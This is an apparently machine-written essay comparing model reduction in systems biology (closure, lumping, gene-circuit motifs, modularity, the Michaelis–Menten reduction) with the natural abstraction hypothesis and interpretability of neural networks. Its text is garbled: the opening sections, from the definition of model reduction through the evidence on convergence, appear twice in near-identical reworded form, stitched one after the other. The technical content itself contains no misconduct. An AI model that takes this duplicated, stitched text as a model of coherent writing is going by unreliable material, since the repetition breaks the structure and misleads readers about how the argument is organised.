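# Model reduction in systems biology and the search for natural abstractions in neural networks

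## What is being reduced, and what would count as a natural abstraction

Model reduction replaces a mathematical model with a smaller one that still predicts chosen outputs to a stated accuracy. Systems biologists, who model whole networks of interacting molecules, increasingly need it. Their models now commonly contain hundreds or even thousands of variables, as Snowden, van der Graaf and Tindall (2017) point out in *Methods of Model Reduction for Large-Scale Biological Systems*. Computers can simulate most of these models easily, but a person reading the equations may still not understand why the cell behaves as it does.

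Trained neural networks pose much the same difficulty. Anyone with access to a network can inspect every number inside it, but the numbers alone explain very little. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how networks compute their outputs, look for shorter descriptions. Some also expect the right description to consist of concepts that people already use, because the structure of the world favours those concepts over others. This is the natural abstraction hypothesis. It is an open question whether the biologists' methods can help find such concepts inside a network.

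### Two kinds of model

A biochemical model is a set of rate equations. Its state variables are the quantities that change as the model runs, usually the concentrations of different molecules. Its parameters stay fixed and are usually rate constants, which set how fast each reaction goes. In the simplest case, a reaction's speed is its rate constant multiplied by the concentrations of the molecules that enter it. The rate at which a molecule's concentration changes is the total speed of the reactions that make it minus the total speed of those that use it up.

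Eilertsen, Romanovski and colleagues (2026), in *Lumping of reaction networks*, give an example with only two molecules. The first turns into the second, and the second breaks down:

dx₁/dt = −k·x₁

dx₂/dt = k·x₁ − ℓ·x₂

The state variables are the concentrations x₁ and x₂, and the parameters are k and ℓ. Given the parameters and the starting concentrations, the equations determine the concentrations at all later times. Larger models have the same form but many more equations.

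A neural network also has some numbers that change and others that stay fixed. An input, such as the pixels of a photograph, enters as a list of numbers, and each layer turns the list it receives into a new one. Each unit in a layer multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the unit's activation. Training adjusts the weights, often billions of them, until the final layer gives good answers. After that, the weights stay fixed and only the activations differ from one input to the next. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the weights as implementing an algorithm whose steps transform the activations to produce an output.

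So activations correspond roughly to state variables and weights to parameters. Rate equations keep the same constants over time, whereas each layer of an ordinary layered network has its own weights. The input passes through each layer once, so depth takes the place of time. Recurrent networks are closer to the biological case because they apply the same weights repeatedly.

### Choosing what to keep

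No reduced model reproduces everything, so the modeler has to choose what it should reproduce. A quantity of interest is an output that the reduced model must reproduce under stated conditions. Snowden and colleagues write the outputs of the full model as y(t) and those of the reduced model as ȳ(t), and measure the error as the size of the difference, ‖y(t) − ȳ(t)‖. This measure does not include errors in anything outside y.

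The choice of quantity to preserve has a large effect on how far a model can be reduced. *Approximate Constrained Lumping of Chemical Reaction Networks* (2024) includes a 24-variable model in which the quantity of interest is the amount of phosphorylation at one site on a protein, meaning the number of copies of the protein with a phosphate group there. This amount is the sum of ten of the variables. A 19-variable model reproduces its changes over time exactly, and approximate versions have 14 or 8 variables. A biologist interested in a different site would need a different reduction. For a language model, the quantity of interest might be the probability it assigns to each possible next word over a specified collection of texts. The smallest adequate description may be different for a different collection.

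### Closure

Reduced variables are closed if their future can be predicted from those variables alone. A summary that lacks closure can match the current output and still be useless for predicting what comes next.

Quanta Magazine's *The New Math of How Large-Scale Order Emerges* uses a lift to explain closure. Suppose the summary consists of the current floor, the direction of travel and the buttons passengers have already pressed. If no one presses another button, this is enough to work out where the lift goes next, and the state of its cables and motor adds nothing. The floor number alone is a good summary of where the lift is, but it is not closed, because a lift at the fourth floor may next arrive at the third or the fifth. Even a complete record of the floors it has visited does not settle which, since the record leaves out the buttons.

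The two-molecule model behaves the same way. The total amount x₁ + x₂ is not enough to predict its own future, because it falls at the rate ℓ·x₂, which depends on how much of the total is already in the second form. If all of it is in the first form, the total does not fall at first. With k = 2 and ℓ = 1, the weighted total 2x₁ + x₂ is a better summary. It shrinks at a rate equal to its own value, so its future can be predicted without knowing x₁ and x₂ separately.

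Rosas (2025), in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, gives a general definition. Let X be the detailed state and Z a summary computed from it. The summary is closed if

I(past of X; future of Z) = I(past of Z; future of Z)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In words, the full detailed history predicts the summary no better than the summary's own history does.

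One of his examples is a gas of n particles in two connected chambers. At each step at most one particle, picked at random, changes sides. If m particles are on the right, the chance that the next step lowers that number is proportional to m/n, regardless of which particles they are. The count is therefore closed. An observer who tracks the gas through noisy measurements saves a lot of computation by tracking only the count. With 40 particles there are 2⁴⁰ possible arrangements, and Rosas calculates that a very fast supercomputer would take around fourteen days to update the observer's beliefs about them once. Updating beliefs about the count takes 41 numbers and a few femtoseconds. However, adding up the noisy measurements discards some of the evidence about the count.

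Rosas also tried the idea on a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory in which every neuron connects to every other and the network settles into one of several stored patterns. He stored the letters G, J and R in all their rotations and reflections on a grid of 20 by 20 neurons. Summaries that respected those symmetries, such as which letter the network was approaching regardless of its orientation, predicted their own values 250 steps later substantially better than arbitrary summaries of the same size. This is a case of closure in a neural network, but an easy one, because a formula set the weights and Rosas had put the symmetries there himself. With a language model, nobody knows in advance which symmetries to look for.

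Closure also comes in degrees. Heart muscle cells pump together despite differences in gene activity and protein concentrations, yet a single wrong letter in a DNA sequence can be catastrophic. According to Quanta Magazine, Rosas calls this partial independence "leaky" and wonders whether living things benefit from it. Trained networks may also lack exact closure.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

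Closure is relative to a summary that somebody has proposed. The natural abstraction hypothesis is a claim about which summaries the world itself offers. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want), set it out in 2021 in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. He divided it into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system holds all the information that matters far away from it.
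- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of learners, artificial ones included, come to use approximately the same summaries.

Wentworth illustrates abstractability with a gear. It is a huge number of atoms in motion, but anyone predicting the rest of the gearbox needs only its angle of rotation. When balls bounce without friction in a box, chaos soon makes their individual positions and speeds unpredictable, and only the energy, the number of balls and the volume remain useful for prediction. Wentworth regards abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims, and convergence as a more mathematical one that theorems should settle as far as possible. He and David Lorell later defined the idea more strictly as a natural latent, a variable that makes the parts of a system independent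 once its value is known and that an observer can determine from each part alone.

"Far away" determines what Wentworth's summary must keep, as the quantity of interest does for a reduced model in biology. A biologist picks one output and reduces the model to suit it, but Wentworth's summary has to serve for practically any prediction about distant things, whoever is making it. This is a much stronger requirement, so a reduction that meets the biologist's standard may fall well short of it.

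Interpretability researchers care because the answer determines what they can expect to find. If all three claims hold, a network trained on enough data about the world should contain representations of trees and cars that a person could recognise. Wentworth draws this conclusion in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast. If convergence fails, a researcher who has deciphered one network must start again with the next. If only human-compatibility fails, different networks might learn the same concepts, but ones that no person has. The answer matters even more for alignment, because people's values concern things like trees and other people, and hardly ever the positions of particles. A machine that is to respect those values needs to represent those concepts in a form people can locate.

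The evidence so far favours some convergence. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have done nearly all the work of picking out possible meanings before they hear the word. They also cite researchers' success in grafting parts of one network onto another and in merging separate networks. The argument from babies seems to me the weaker one here, because their quick learning could come from their shared biology. The grafting and merging results are directly about machines, but today's networks often have similar designs and training data, which would also make them agree.

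## What is being reduced, and what would count as a natural abstraction

Model reduction replaces a mathematical model with a smaller one that still predicts chosen outputs to a stated accuracy. Systems biologists, who model whole networks of interacting molecules, increasingly need it because their models now commonly contain hundreds or even thousands of variables (Snowden, van der Graaf and Tindall, 2017, *Methods of Model Reduction for Large-Scale Biological Systems*). Computers can simulate even very complex models of this kind, but a person reading the equations may still not understand why the cell behaves as it does.

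Trained neural networks pose much the same difficulty. Anyone with access to a network can inspect every number inside it, but can learn very little from the numbers alone. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how a network computes its outputs, therefore look for shorter descriptions. Some also expect the right description to consist of concepts that people already use, because the structure of the world favours those concepts over others. This is the natural abstraction hypothesis. It is an open question whether the biologists' methods can help find such concepts inside a network.

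### Two kinds of model

A biochemical model is a set of rate equations. Its state variables, usually the concentrations of molecules, change as the model runs. Its parameters stay fixed during the run and are usually rate constants, which set how fast each reaction goes. In the simplest case, a reaction's speed is its rate constant multiplied by the concentrations of the molecules that enter it. The rate at which a molecule's concentration changes is the total speed of the reactions that make it minus the total speed of those that use it up.

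Eilertsen, Romanovski and colleagues (2026), in *Lumping of reaction networks*, give an example with only two molecules. The first turns into the second, and the second breaks down:

dx₁/dt = −k·x₁

dx₂/dt = k·x₁ − ℓ·x₂

The state variables are the concentrations x₁ and x₂, and the parameters are k and ℓ. Given the parameters and the starting concentrations, the equations determine the concentrations at all later times. Larger models have the same form but many more equations.

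A neural network also has numbers that change and numbers that stay fixed. An input, such as a photograph's pixels, enters as a list of numbers, and each layer turns the list it receives into a new one. Every unit in the layer multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, for instance one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is that unit's activation. Training adjusts the weights until the final layer gives good answers. After that, the weights stay fixed and only the activations differ from one input to the next. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the learned parameters as implementing an algorithm that transforms the activations step by step to produce an output.

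Activations correspond roughly to state variables, and weights to parameters. The match is loose because rate equations run through time with one set of constants, whereas an ordinary layered network passes its input once through a series of layers, each with its own weights, so depth takes the place of time. Recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly, are closer to the biological case.

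### Choosing what to keep

A smaller model usually loses something, so the modeller has to choose what it must keep. A quantity of interest is an output that the reduced model has to reproduce under stated conditions. Snowden and colleagues write the outputs of the full model as y(t) and those of the reduced model as ȳ(t), and measure the error as the size of the difference, ‖y(t) − ȳ(t)‖. This measure ignores errors in anything outside y.

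The choice of the quantity of interest affects how far a model can be reduced. *Approximate Constrained Lumping of Chemical Reaction Networks* (2024) contains a model with 24 variables in which the quantity of interest is the amount of phosphorylation (the attachment of phosphate groups) at one particular site, given by the sum of ten of the variables. A model with 19 variables reproduces this amount over time without error, and approximate versions have 14 or 8 variables. A biologist who cared about a different site might need a different reduction. For a language model, the quantity of interest could be the probability it assigns to each possible next word over a stated collection of texts. The smallest adequate description may depend on which collection is used.

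### Closure

Closure means that the reduced variables alone are enough to predict their own future. Without it, a summary can match the current output and still be useless for predicting what comes next.

Quanta Magazine's *The New Math of How Large-Scale Order Emerges* explains closure with the example of a lift. The lift's current floor, its direction of travel and the buttons already pressed are enough to predict where it goes next, unless someone presses another button. Knowing the state of the cables and motor doesn't improve the prediction. The floor alone describes where the lift is, but it is not a closed summary, because a lift at the fourth floor may next arrive at the third or the fifth. Even a complete record of the floors it has visited doesn't determine which, since the record leaves out the buttons.

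The two-molecule model behaves the same way. We can't predict the total amount x₁ + x₂ from its current value alone, because it falls at the rate ℓ·x₂, which depends on how much of the total is in the second form. If all of it is in the first form, the total does not fall at first. With k = 2 and ℓ = 1, the weighted total 2x₁ + x₂ works better because it shrinks at a rate equal to its own value, so we can predict it without knowing x₁ and x₂ separately.

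Rosas (2025), in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, gives a general definition. Let X be the detailed state and Z a summary computed from it. The summary is closed if

I(past of X; future of Z) = I(past of Z; future of Z)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In words, the full detailed history predicts the summary no better than the summary's own history does.

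One of his examples is a gas of n particles in two connected chambers. At each step, at most one particle, picked at random, changes sides. If m particles are on the right, the chance that the next step lowers that number is proportional to m/n, whichever particles they are, so the count is closed. An observer with only noisy measurements can therefore track the gas with far less computation by following the count. With 40 particles there are 2⁴⁰ arrangements, and Rosas calculates that a very fast supercomputer would take about fourteen days to update the observer's beliefs about them once. Beliefs about the count need only 41 numbers, and updating them would take a few femtoseconds. However, adding up the noisy measurements discards some of the evidence about the count.

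Rosas also tried the idea on a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory in which every neuron connects to every other and the network settles into one of several stored patterns. He stored the letters G, J and R in all their rotations and reflections on a grid of 20 by 20 neurons. Summaries that respected those symmetries, such as which letter the network was approaching in any orientation, predicted their own values 250 steps later substantially better than arbitrary summaries of the same size. This is a real case of closure in a neural network, but an easy one. A formula fixed the weights, and Rosas knew which symmetries to look for because he had put them there, an advantage nobody has with a language model.

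Closure also comes in degrees. Heart muscle cells pump together despite differences in gene activity and protein concentrations, but a single wrong letter in a DNA sequence can be catastrophic. Quanta Magazine describes this as leakage between levels, and Rosas wonders whether living things benefit from it. It may also be unrealistic to expect exact closure in a trained network.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

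Anyone can propose a summary and then check whether it is closed. The natural abstraction hypothesis goes further and concerns which summaries the world itself makes available. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want), set it out in 2021 in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. He divided it into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system holds all the information that matters far away from it.
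- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of learners come to use approximately the same summaries.

A gear illustrates abstractability. It consists of a huge number of atoms in motion, but anyone predicting the rest of the gearbox needs only its angle of rotation. For balls bouncing elastically in a box, chaos soon scrambles every detail of position and speed, leaving only the energy, the number of balls and the volume. Wentworth regards abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims. He considers convergence more mathematical and would ideally like to prove theorems about it. He and David Lorell later gave the idea a stricter form called the natural latent, which is a variable that makes the parts of a system independent once an observer knows its value, and that the observer can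 read off from each part alone.

Here, "far away" determines what the summary must preserve, as the quantity of interest does in biology. A biologist picks one output and reduces the model to suit it. Wentworth's summary has to support broad classes of predictions about distant things, no matter who makes them. This requirement is much stronger, and a reduction that meets the biologist's standard may fall well short of it.

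If the natural abstraction hypothesis holds, interpretability researchers should be able to look inside a network and find representations of these shared abstractions, as Wentworth argues in the 2022 AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. If convergence fails, a researcher who has deciphered one network may have to start again with the next. If only human-compatibility fails, networks might share concepts that no person has. The hypothesis also matters for alignment, because people care about things like trees and other people, and hardly ever about the states of particles. To respect those concerns, a machine needs to have the concepts in some form that people can locate.

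The evidence so far favours some convergence. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) points out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must mostly work out the possible meanings before they hear the word. It also cites researchers' success in grafting parts of one network onto another and in merging separate networks. The argument from babies is weaker here, because their quickness could come from their shared biology. Grafting and merging bear directly on machines, but networks that are alike in design and training data would tend to agree anyway.

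Some evidence points the other way. Sharkey and colleagues cite image models that recognise elephants more by the texture of their skin than by their shape, and a small network that solved a simple arithmetic task by a method researchers understood only in retrospect. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay from May 2026, proposes a weaker view by analogy with evolution. Sharks and dolphins look alike because similar pressures shaped them, and on this view learners likewise share concepts when they face similar pressures in similar surroundings. Such agreement could be real and useful but still break down when engineers change the architecture or training. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) says that models trained for a similar task sometimes converge in some way, but that it is unclear how far this extends.

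### Small, accurate, stable, meaningful

People use "good abstraction" to cover four properties that need separate tests. A description is small if it has few variables or parameters. It is accurate if it reproduces the quantity of interest within the stated error. It is stable if it still works when conditions change, or if it reappears in a network trained from scratch. It is meaningful if people can say what its variables stand for.

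An accurate description is easy to produce if it can be any size. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation of a circuit (a part of a network that performs some task) so that every circuit is an interpretation of itself, and adds that this interpretation is not very useful. Small size alone is just as easy to achieve, since the arbitrary summaries in Rosas's experiment were exactly as small as the good ones.

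A small, accurate description can still be unstable under changes in parameters. The weighted total 2x₁ + x₂ is closed when k = 2 and ℓ = 1. If k rises to 3, that total is no longer closed, but 1.5x₁ + x₂ is. A researcher who found the first combination in one cell would be wrong to look for it in another cell with a different rate constant.

Meaning is the property most easily lost in reduction. Snowden and colleagues divide the methods that exploit differences in speed into those that keep the original variables and those that first mix them into new combinations. Mixing often gives smaller and more accurate models, but their networks are typically "biologically inscrutable". In one study of sugar breakdown in yeast, three mixed variables described the system's repeating cycle accurately, while a conventional reduction to ten variables did significantly worse. A biologist might still reasonably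 prefer the ten-variable model. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth gives a more extreme example for neural networks, in which a system could encrypt everything on the way in, decrypt it on the way out and behave optimally with only noise in the middle. He does not expect training to produce such a system, but good behaviour alone does not rule it out.

### Three families of reduction

Most of the biological methods in the cases below belong to one of three families, which also appear in Voit's (2026) grouping in *Format-Preserving Reduction of Canonical Nonlinear Models*. Timescale separation eliminates fast variables by assuming they have already settled. Lumping replaces many variables with fewer combinations of them, such as sums, that obey their own equations. Sensitivity methods, including sloppy-model analysis, discard parameters or combinations of parameters that barely affect the output.

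Researchers are still testing whether any of these methods can be applied to neural networks. Voit warns that even in biology they work only for certain kinds of system, often depend on an expert's intuition, and may preserve a behaviour without explaining the mechanism behind it. Each variable in a rate equation is the concentration of a known molecule, and it can keep that meaning through reduction if it isn't mixed with other variables. A single neuron in a network often responds to several unrelated things, so its activation has no such clear meaning. Researchers are therefore interested in new units, such as the features that a sparse autoencoder extracts by rewriting a network's activity as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as guided by the belief that networks admit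 a description people can understand. Reduction has to produce that description for a neural network, whereas a biological model starts out understandable and may become less so when it is reduced.

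## Gene circuits in E. coli: the argument that evolved systems can be understood

In *Book Review: Design Principles of Biological Circuits* (2019), Wentworth says that systems biologist Uri Alon's textbook *An Introduction to Systems Biology* was a major reason he came to expect understandable structure inside organisms and neural networks. He used to see no reason to expect it, because cells arose by random mutation and selection, and neither process favours designs that people can follow.

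Much of the book's evidence comes from the gut bacterium *E. coli*. This evidence is relevant to neural networks only if whatever made the bacterium's circuits orderly also operates during training.

### Patterns that chance does not explain

*E. coli* has about 4,500 proteins. About 300 are transcription factors, which turn genes on or off in response to conditions such as starvation or damaged DNA. Biologists draw this system as a network, with an arrow from each transcription factor's gene to every gene it controls. The network Alon analyses has 424 nodes and 519 arrows.

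If each of the network's 519 arrows pointed at a random node, each would have a 1 in 424 chance of pointing back to where it started, so about 519/424 ≈ 1.2 genes would regulate themselves. In the real network, 40 do. This makes self-regulation a network motif, a pattern that occurs much more often than chance predicts. Alon's main example is the feed-forward loop, in which one transcription factor, X, controls another, Y, and both control a third gene, Z. The real network has 42 of these loops, while random networks have 1.7 ± 1.3.

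The loop count is less impressive than it looks, because two pairs of regulators account for at least 12 of the loops in *The 42 feed forward loops in the E. coli transcriptional regulatory network*. Each pair controls several groups of genes, so it appears in several loops. In *What Determines the Assembly of Transcriptional Network Motifs in Escherichia coli?*, Camas and Poyatos (2008) found that a transcription factor's tendency to form such loops depends on how many genes it regulates.

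The choice of random network matters too. The figure of 1.7 is about what we get if arrows can land anywhere, since (519/424)³ ≈ 1.8. Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006), in *Network motifs*, describe a stricter comparison that shuffles the arrows but keeps the number at each node the same. They also cite a comparison that accounted for physical distance, in which a different pattern, the bi-fan, was the most common.

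### What one loop does

Each of the three arrows in a feed-forward loop can represent activation or repression, so there are eight types of loop (Mangan and Alon, *Structure and function of the feed-forward loop network motif*). Two of these types make up 80% of the loops in *E. coli*.

One loop controls the digestion of arabinose, a sugar that the bacterium uses only when it has no glucose. According to *Statistical model comparison applied to common network motifs*, X is a transcription factor called CRP, Y is another called AraC, and Z is the set of genes for taking in and breaking down arabinose. Suppose arabinose is present throughout:

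1. Glucose runs out, and a chemical signal activates CRP.
2. CRP turns on the gene for AraC. It also acts directly on the arabinose genes, but they need AraC as well, so they stay off.
3. AraC builds up and binds arabinose, which activates it.
4. When there is enough active AraC, the arabinose genes turn on.
5. If glucose returns, CRP stops working and the arabinose genes turn off immediately, even if some AraC is left.

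The response is slow to start and quick to stop. Mangan, Zaslaver and Alon call this a sign-sensitive delay in *The coherent feedforward loop serves as a sign-sensitive delay element*. In a simulation in *Modeling gene regulatory network motifs using statecharts*, Z turns on two steps after X appears but turns off one step after X disappears. The delay probably benefits the cell by keeping it from making digestive proteins every time glucose drops briefly. *The Dynamics of Inducible Genetic Circuits* (2026) describes such filtering as a hypothesis about the delay's purpose.

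A short calculation gives the length of the delay. Suppose that active CRP causes the cell to make AraC at a constant rate β, and that the cell loses AraC at a rate α times its concentration Y:

dY/dt = β − α·Y

Starting from zero, Y(t) = (β/α)(1 − e^(−αt)). If the arabinose genes need a concentration K, they turn on after a time

T = (1/α) · ln[1 / (1 − αK/β)]

When K is half the maximum concentration β/α, the delay is ln 2/α, which is the half-life of AraC. A gap in the glucose supply shorter than this produces no response. If K is greater than β/α, the genes never turn on. With the same wiring, the rate constants determine whether the circuit works.

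The logic at the target gene matters just as much. *Systems Modeling at Multiple Levels of Regulation* explains that if either transcription factor is enough to turn on Z, the delay occurs when Z turns off rather than when it turns on, so Z stays on for a while after X has gone.

Ingram and colleagues based their main objection to motifs on this kind of difference. They modelled the bi-fan, in which two transcription factors control the same two genes, using about 30 rate equations and variants based on yeast. When both factors activated a gene, it behaved like an AND gate if both had to bind and like an OR gate if one was enough, although the wiring diagram is the same in both cases. They found no behaviour characteristic of the bi-fan, and concluded that biologists need rate constants or measurements over time to say what a motif does.

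Alon can reply that he works out the chemistry of each motif as well as counting how often it occurs. Ahnert and Fink (2016) offer a different reply in *Form and function in gene regulatory networks*. They accept that wiring does not strongly determine which patterns of gene activity a circuit produces, but they define function more broadly, for instance by the variety of repeating cycles the circuit can settle into. After examining all 104 distinct three-node motifs, they argue that wiring does determine properties of this kind. This claim is weaker than saying that each motif has one job. A wiring diagram is small and recurs, but it cannot be an accurate model without numerical parameters.

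Wiring is even less informative in a neural network. In the simplest layered design, every unit connects to every unit in the next layer both before and after training, so counting connections can't distinguish a trained network from a random one. Researchers have to look at the weights, which they can read exactly, whereas the rate constants in a gene circuit are difficult to measure.

### The circuits that reach a textbook

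Wentworth's stronger argument is that some jobs are so demanding that only a few designs can do them. Take a cell that senses a chemical outside it through receptors on its surface. The number of receptors, R, varies at random, and with a simple detector 20% more receptors would mean a 20% stronger signal. In the design that Alon describes, the receptors both activate and deactivate a molecule inside the cell. Let x be the active fraction of that molecule, and let a and b be the rates of activation and deactivation per receptor, which depend on the outside chemical. At equilibrium the two processes balance:

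a·R·(1 − x) = b·R·x, so x = a/(a + b)

R cancels out, and extra receptors only bring the cell to the same level faster. A design that looks wasteful at first has a clear purpose. Wentworth also reports a brute-force search for chemical systems that could lay out body parts reliably. Only a few small regions of the parameter space worked, and they all used a similar mechanism. Other tasks constrain the design less. For example, two different circuits can produce the same adaptation curve.

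Readers of the review objected that a textbook is a biased sample. Researchers write chapters about mechanisms they have worked out, and many others may exist that nobody can explain. The same bias could affect the network map, because simple connections are easier to detect than complicated ones.

Wentworth answered that there will always be some systems that biologists don't yet understand, but that this doesn't make them impossible to understand. He thought the main evidence that a particular system can't be understood would be people trying to understand it and failing. This is reasonable, but it doesn't remove the bias. A fair test would choose circuits before anyone knew whether they made sense, then count how many of them biologists could explain. The textbook shows that evolution can produce understandable circuits, but not how much of a cell consists of them.

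### Why circuits might become modular

A modular system consists of parts with many connections inside them and few between them. Organisms have many such parts, from protein subunits to lungs. Simulated evolution usually produces non-modular systems, so mutation and selection are not enough to explain the modularity of organisms.

Nadav Kashtan and Alon proposed that modularity evolves when the goal varies in a modular way. In experiments that Wentworth describes in *Evolution of Modularity* (2019), they evolved small logic circuits on a computer. With a fixed goal, the circuits came out tangled. When they instead changed the goal every 20 generations, replacing only one or two pieces each time, the circuits evolved faster and became modular, with parts that matched the parts of the goal.

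A similar task for neural networks shows why this might happen. A network takes input from an artificial retina of eight pixels and has to report whether there are objects on both the left and the right. Later the goal changes to reporting whether there is an object on at least one side. A network with separate left and right detectors needs to change only the final step, while one without them may need changes throughout. Each time the goal changes, the modular networks should adapt first and leave more descendants.

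Modularity depends on how the goals vary. According to *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012), goals that changed at random did not produce modules, and modularity declined when the goals stopped varying.

Wentworth concludes that modularity in a system evolves to match modularity in its environment. This is close to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which he set out two years later, because it means divisions in the world reappear inside whatever adapts to it. His examples are qualitative. Animals face changes in food and terrain more or less independently, and they have separate organs for digestion and movement. The ribosome, which builds proteins, has done much the same job throughout its evolution, and most of its pieces have no obvious separate function.

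In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) cite one quantitative result in favour of the idea that changing environments produce modularity: a correlation between how often bacteria's environments change and how modular their metabolic networks are. However, they point out that nobody knows how many environments change in the right way, or fast enough, to have this effect.

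They also tested a rival cause, the cost of connections. They evolved networks on the retina task for 25,000 generations without changing the goal. Some runs rewarded only performance, and others also favoured short connections. The modularity measure Q, which compares the number of connections inside modules with the number expected by chance, was 0.42 with the connection cost and 0.18 without it. The left and right inputs fell into separate modules in 56% of the runs with the cost and in none of the runs without it. When they then changed the goal from "and" to "or", the networks that had evolved with the cost typically adapted in 3 generations, compared with 65 for the others. Combining the cost with varying goals raised modularity further, so both causes may operate in nature.

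Varying goals have also failed to produce modules. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* reports that alternating the target in simulations did not increase modularity under any combination of parameters, even when the target alternated for only half of the genes. In 2022 a team that Wentworth mentored tried to repeat Kashtan and Alon's neural-network experiment. Their networks were not modular with either fixed or varying goals, across many mutation rates and population sizes. The team had used a simpler rule for choosing parents, but an effect as general as Kashtan and Alon proposed should still appear despite that difference. The team suspected that switching repeatedly between the same two goals selects for networks tuned to that particular switch, which need not be modular.

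### Modules in trained networks

All these experiments imitate natural selection, in which random changes arise and the ones that work persist. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error and then adjusts all the weights together. It does not normally penalize connections, and the goal stays fixed. An explanation of modules in bacteria may therefore not apply to language models.

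Wentworth's supporters argue in reply that if a new task requires changing only a tenth of the parameters, any search method, including gradient descent, has fewer to adjust. One person tested this by training image networks to add two handwritten digits. Changing one digit altered the network's activations by 0.68 times their typical size. When the weighting of the two digits in the sum varied during training, this fell to about 0.55, a modest move towards processing the digits separately. The result comes from about four runs.

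Large language models provide more direct evidence. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they wrote pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the difference in answers and selected the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. The sets for two tasks overlapped by 12.9% on average when the tasks were in the same domain, and by 3.0% when they were in different domains.

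They also replaced the selected neurons' activations with those from the alternative question. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains. In GPT-2, an older model that could not do the reasoning tasks, language was separate from the three kinds of reasoning, but these were not separate from one another. The researchers had chosen the four domains to match networks in the human brain, but a clustering method that did not use the domain labels recovered nearly the same groups.

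This result weakens the objection from gradient descent, since nothing in the models' training rewarded them for using fewer neurons. Han and colleagues suggest that interference produces the modules, because an update that improves one kind of reasoning may damage another that uses the same neurons. Varying goals may also contribute, since successive passages of text combine grammar with different kinds of reasoning, but the experiment did not test this. The modules are also loose, in that most of the important neurons differ from task to task even within a domain.

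Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, reached a much less favourable result with Command A+, a model of 218 billion parameters. Its layers contain 128 blocks called experts, of which 8 process each word or piece of a word, along with one that is always active. The researchers picked six families of 16 experts by the kind of text they processed most, and wrote down each family's expected role before disabling any of them. To count as a module, a family had to matter more to its own subject than 16 random experts did, and at least three times as much as it mattered to any other subject.

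Only the Arabic family passed the researchers' strict statistical rule. Disabling it raised the model's perplexity on Arabic text from 8.2 to 49. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next piece of text. The Spanish family passed on one collection of texts but was borderline on another, where disabling its experts also made the model worse at Arabic. The mathematics family looked separate when the researchers measured the probability of correct solutions, but disabling it lowered accuracy on both mathematics and general reasoning questions.

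Han and colleagues selected individual neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, while Salomone and colleagues selected whole experts by how often the model used them, a measure that turned out to be a poor guide to whether the experts formed a module. Dense overlap among experts could therefore hide some separation among neurons. Arabic may have been the easiest case, since its script and vocabulary already set it apart in the text, whereas mathematics and general reasoning probably share some computation.

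## An enzyme reaction: eliminating the fast variable

Besides dividing a system into modules, modellers can separate its fast processes from its slow ones, which is called timescale separation. The standard example is a reaction sped up by a single enzyme, a protein that comes out of the reaction unchanged. For over a century biochemists have described enzymes with the Michaelis–Menten rate law, which replaces four rate equations with one. The example is small enough to check every step, and its long record of misuse shows what happens when modellers apply a reduction outside its limits.

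### From four equations to one

The molecule that an enzyme E acts on is its substrate, S. The two bind to form a complex, C, which either falls apart again or releases a product, P:

E + S ⇌ C → E + P

Binding has the rate constant k_f, falling apart has k_r, and the step that makes the product has k_c. If the same letters also stand for concentrations, the rate equations are those given by Transtrum and Qiu (2015), in *Bridging Mechanistic and Phenomenological Models of Complex Biological Systems*:

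dE/dt = −k_f·E·S + k_r·C + k_c·C

dS/dt = −k_f·E·S + k_r·C

dC/dt = k_f·E·S − k_r·C − k_c·C

dP/dt = k_c·C

Two totals never change. Every enzyme molecule is either free or in a complex, so E + C = E₀, the amount of enzyme at the start. Every substrate molecule is free, in a complex or already product, so S + C + P = S₀. These conservation laws remove two of the four variables with no approximation at all. Only S and C remain:

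dS/dt = −k_f·(E₀ − C)·S + k_r·C

dC/dt = k_f·(E₀ − C)·S − (k_r + k_c)·C

The approximation comes next. If enzyme is scarce, the complex builds up almost at once, while the substrate takes a long time to run down. After that first moment the complex forms almost exactly as fast as it breaks up. Setting dC/dt to zero and solving for C gives

C = E₀·S/(K_M + S), where K_M = (k_r + k_c)/k_f

Product appears at the rate k_c·C, so

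dP/dt = V_max·S/(K_M + S), where V_max = k_c·E₀

This is the Michaelis–Menten law. The complex holds so little of the substrate that S falls at almost the same rate as P rises, which leaves one closed equation in one variable.

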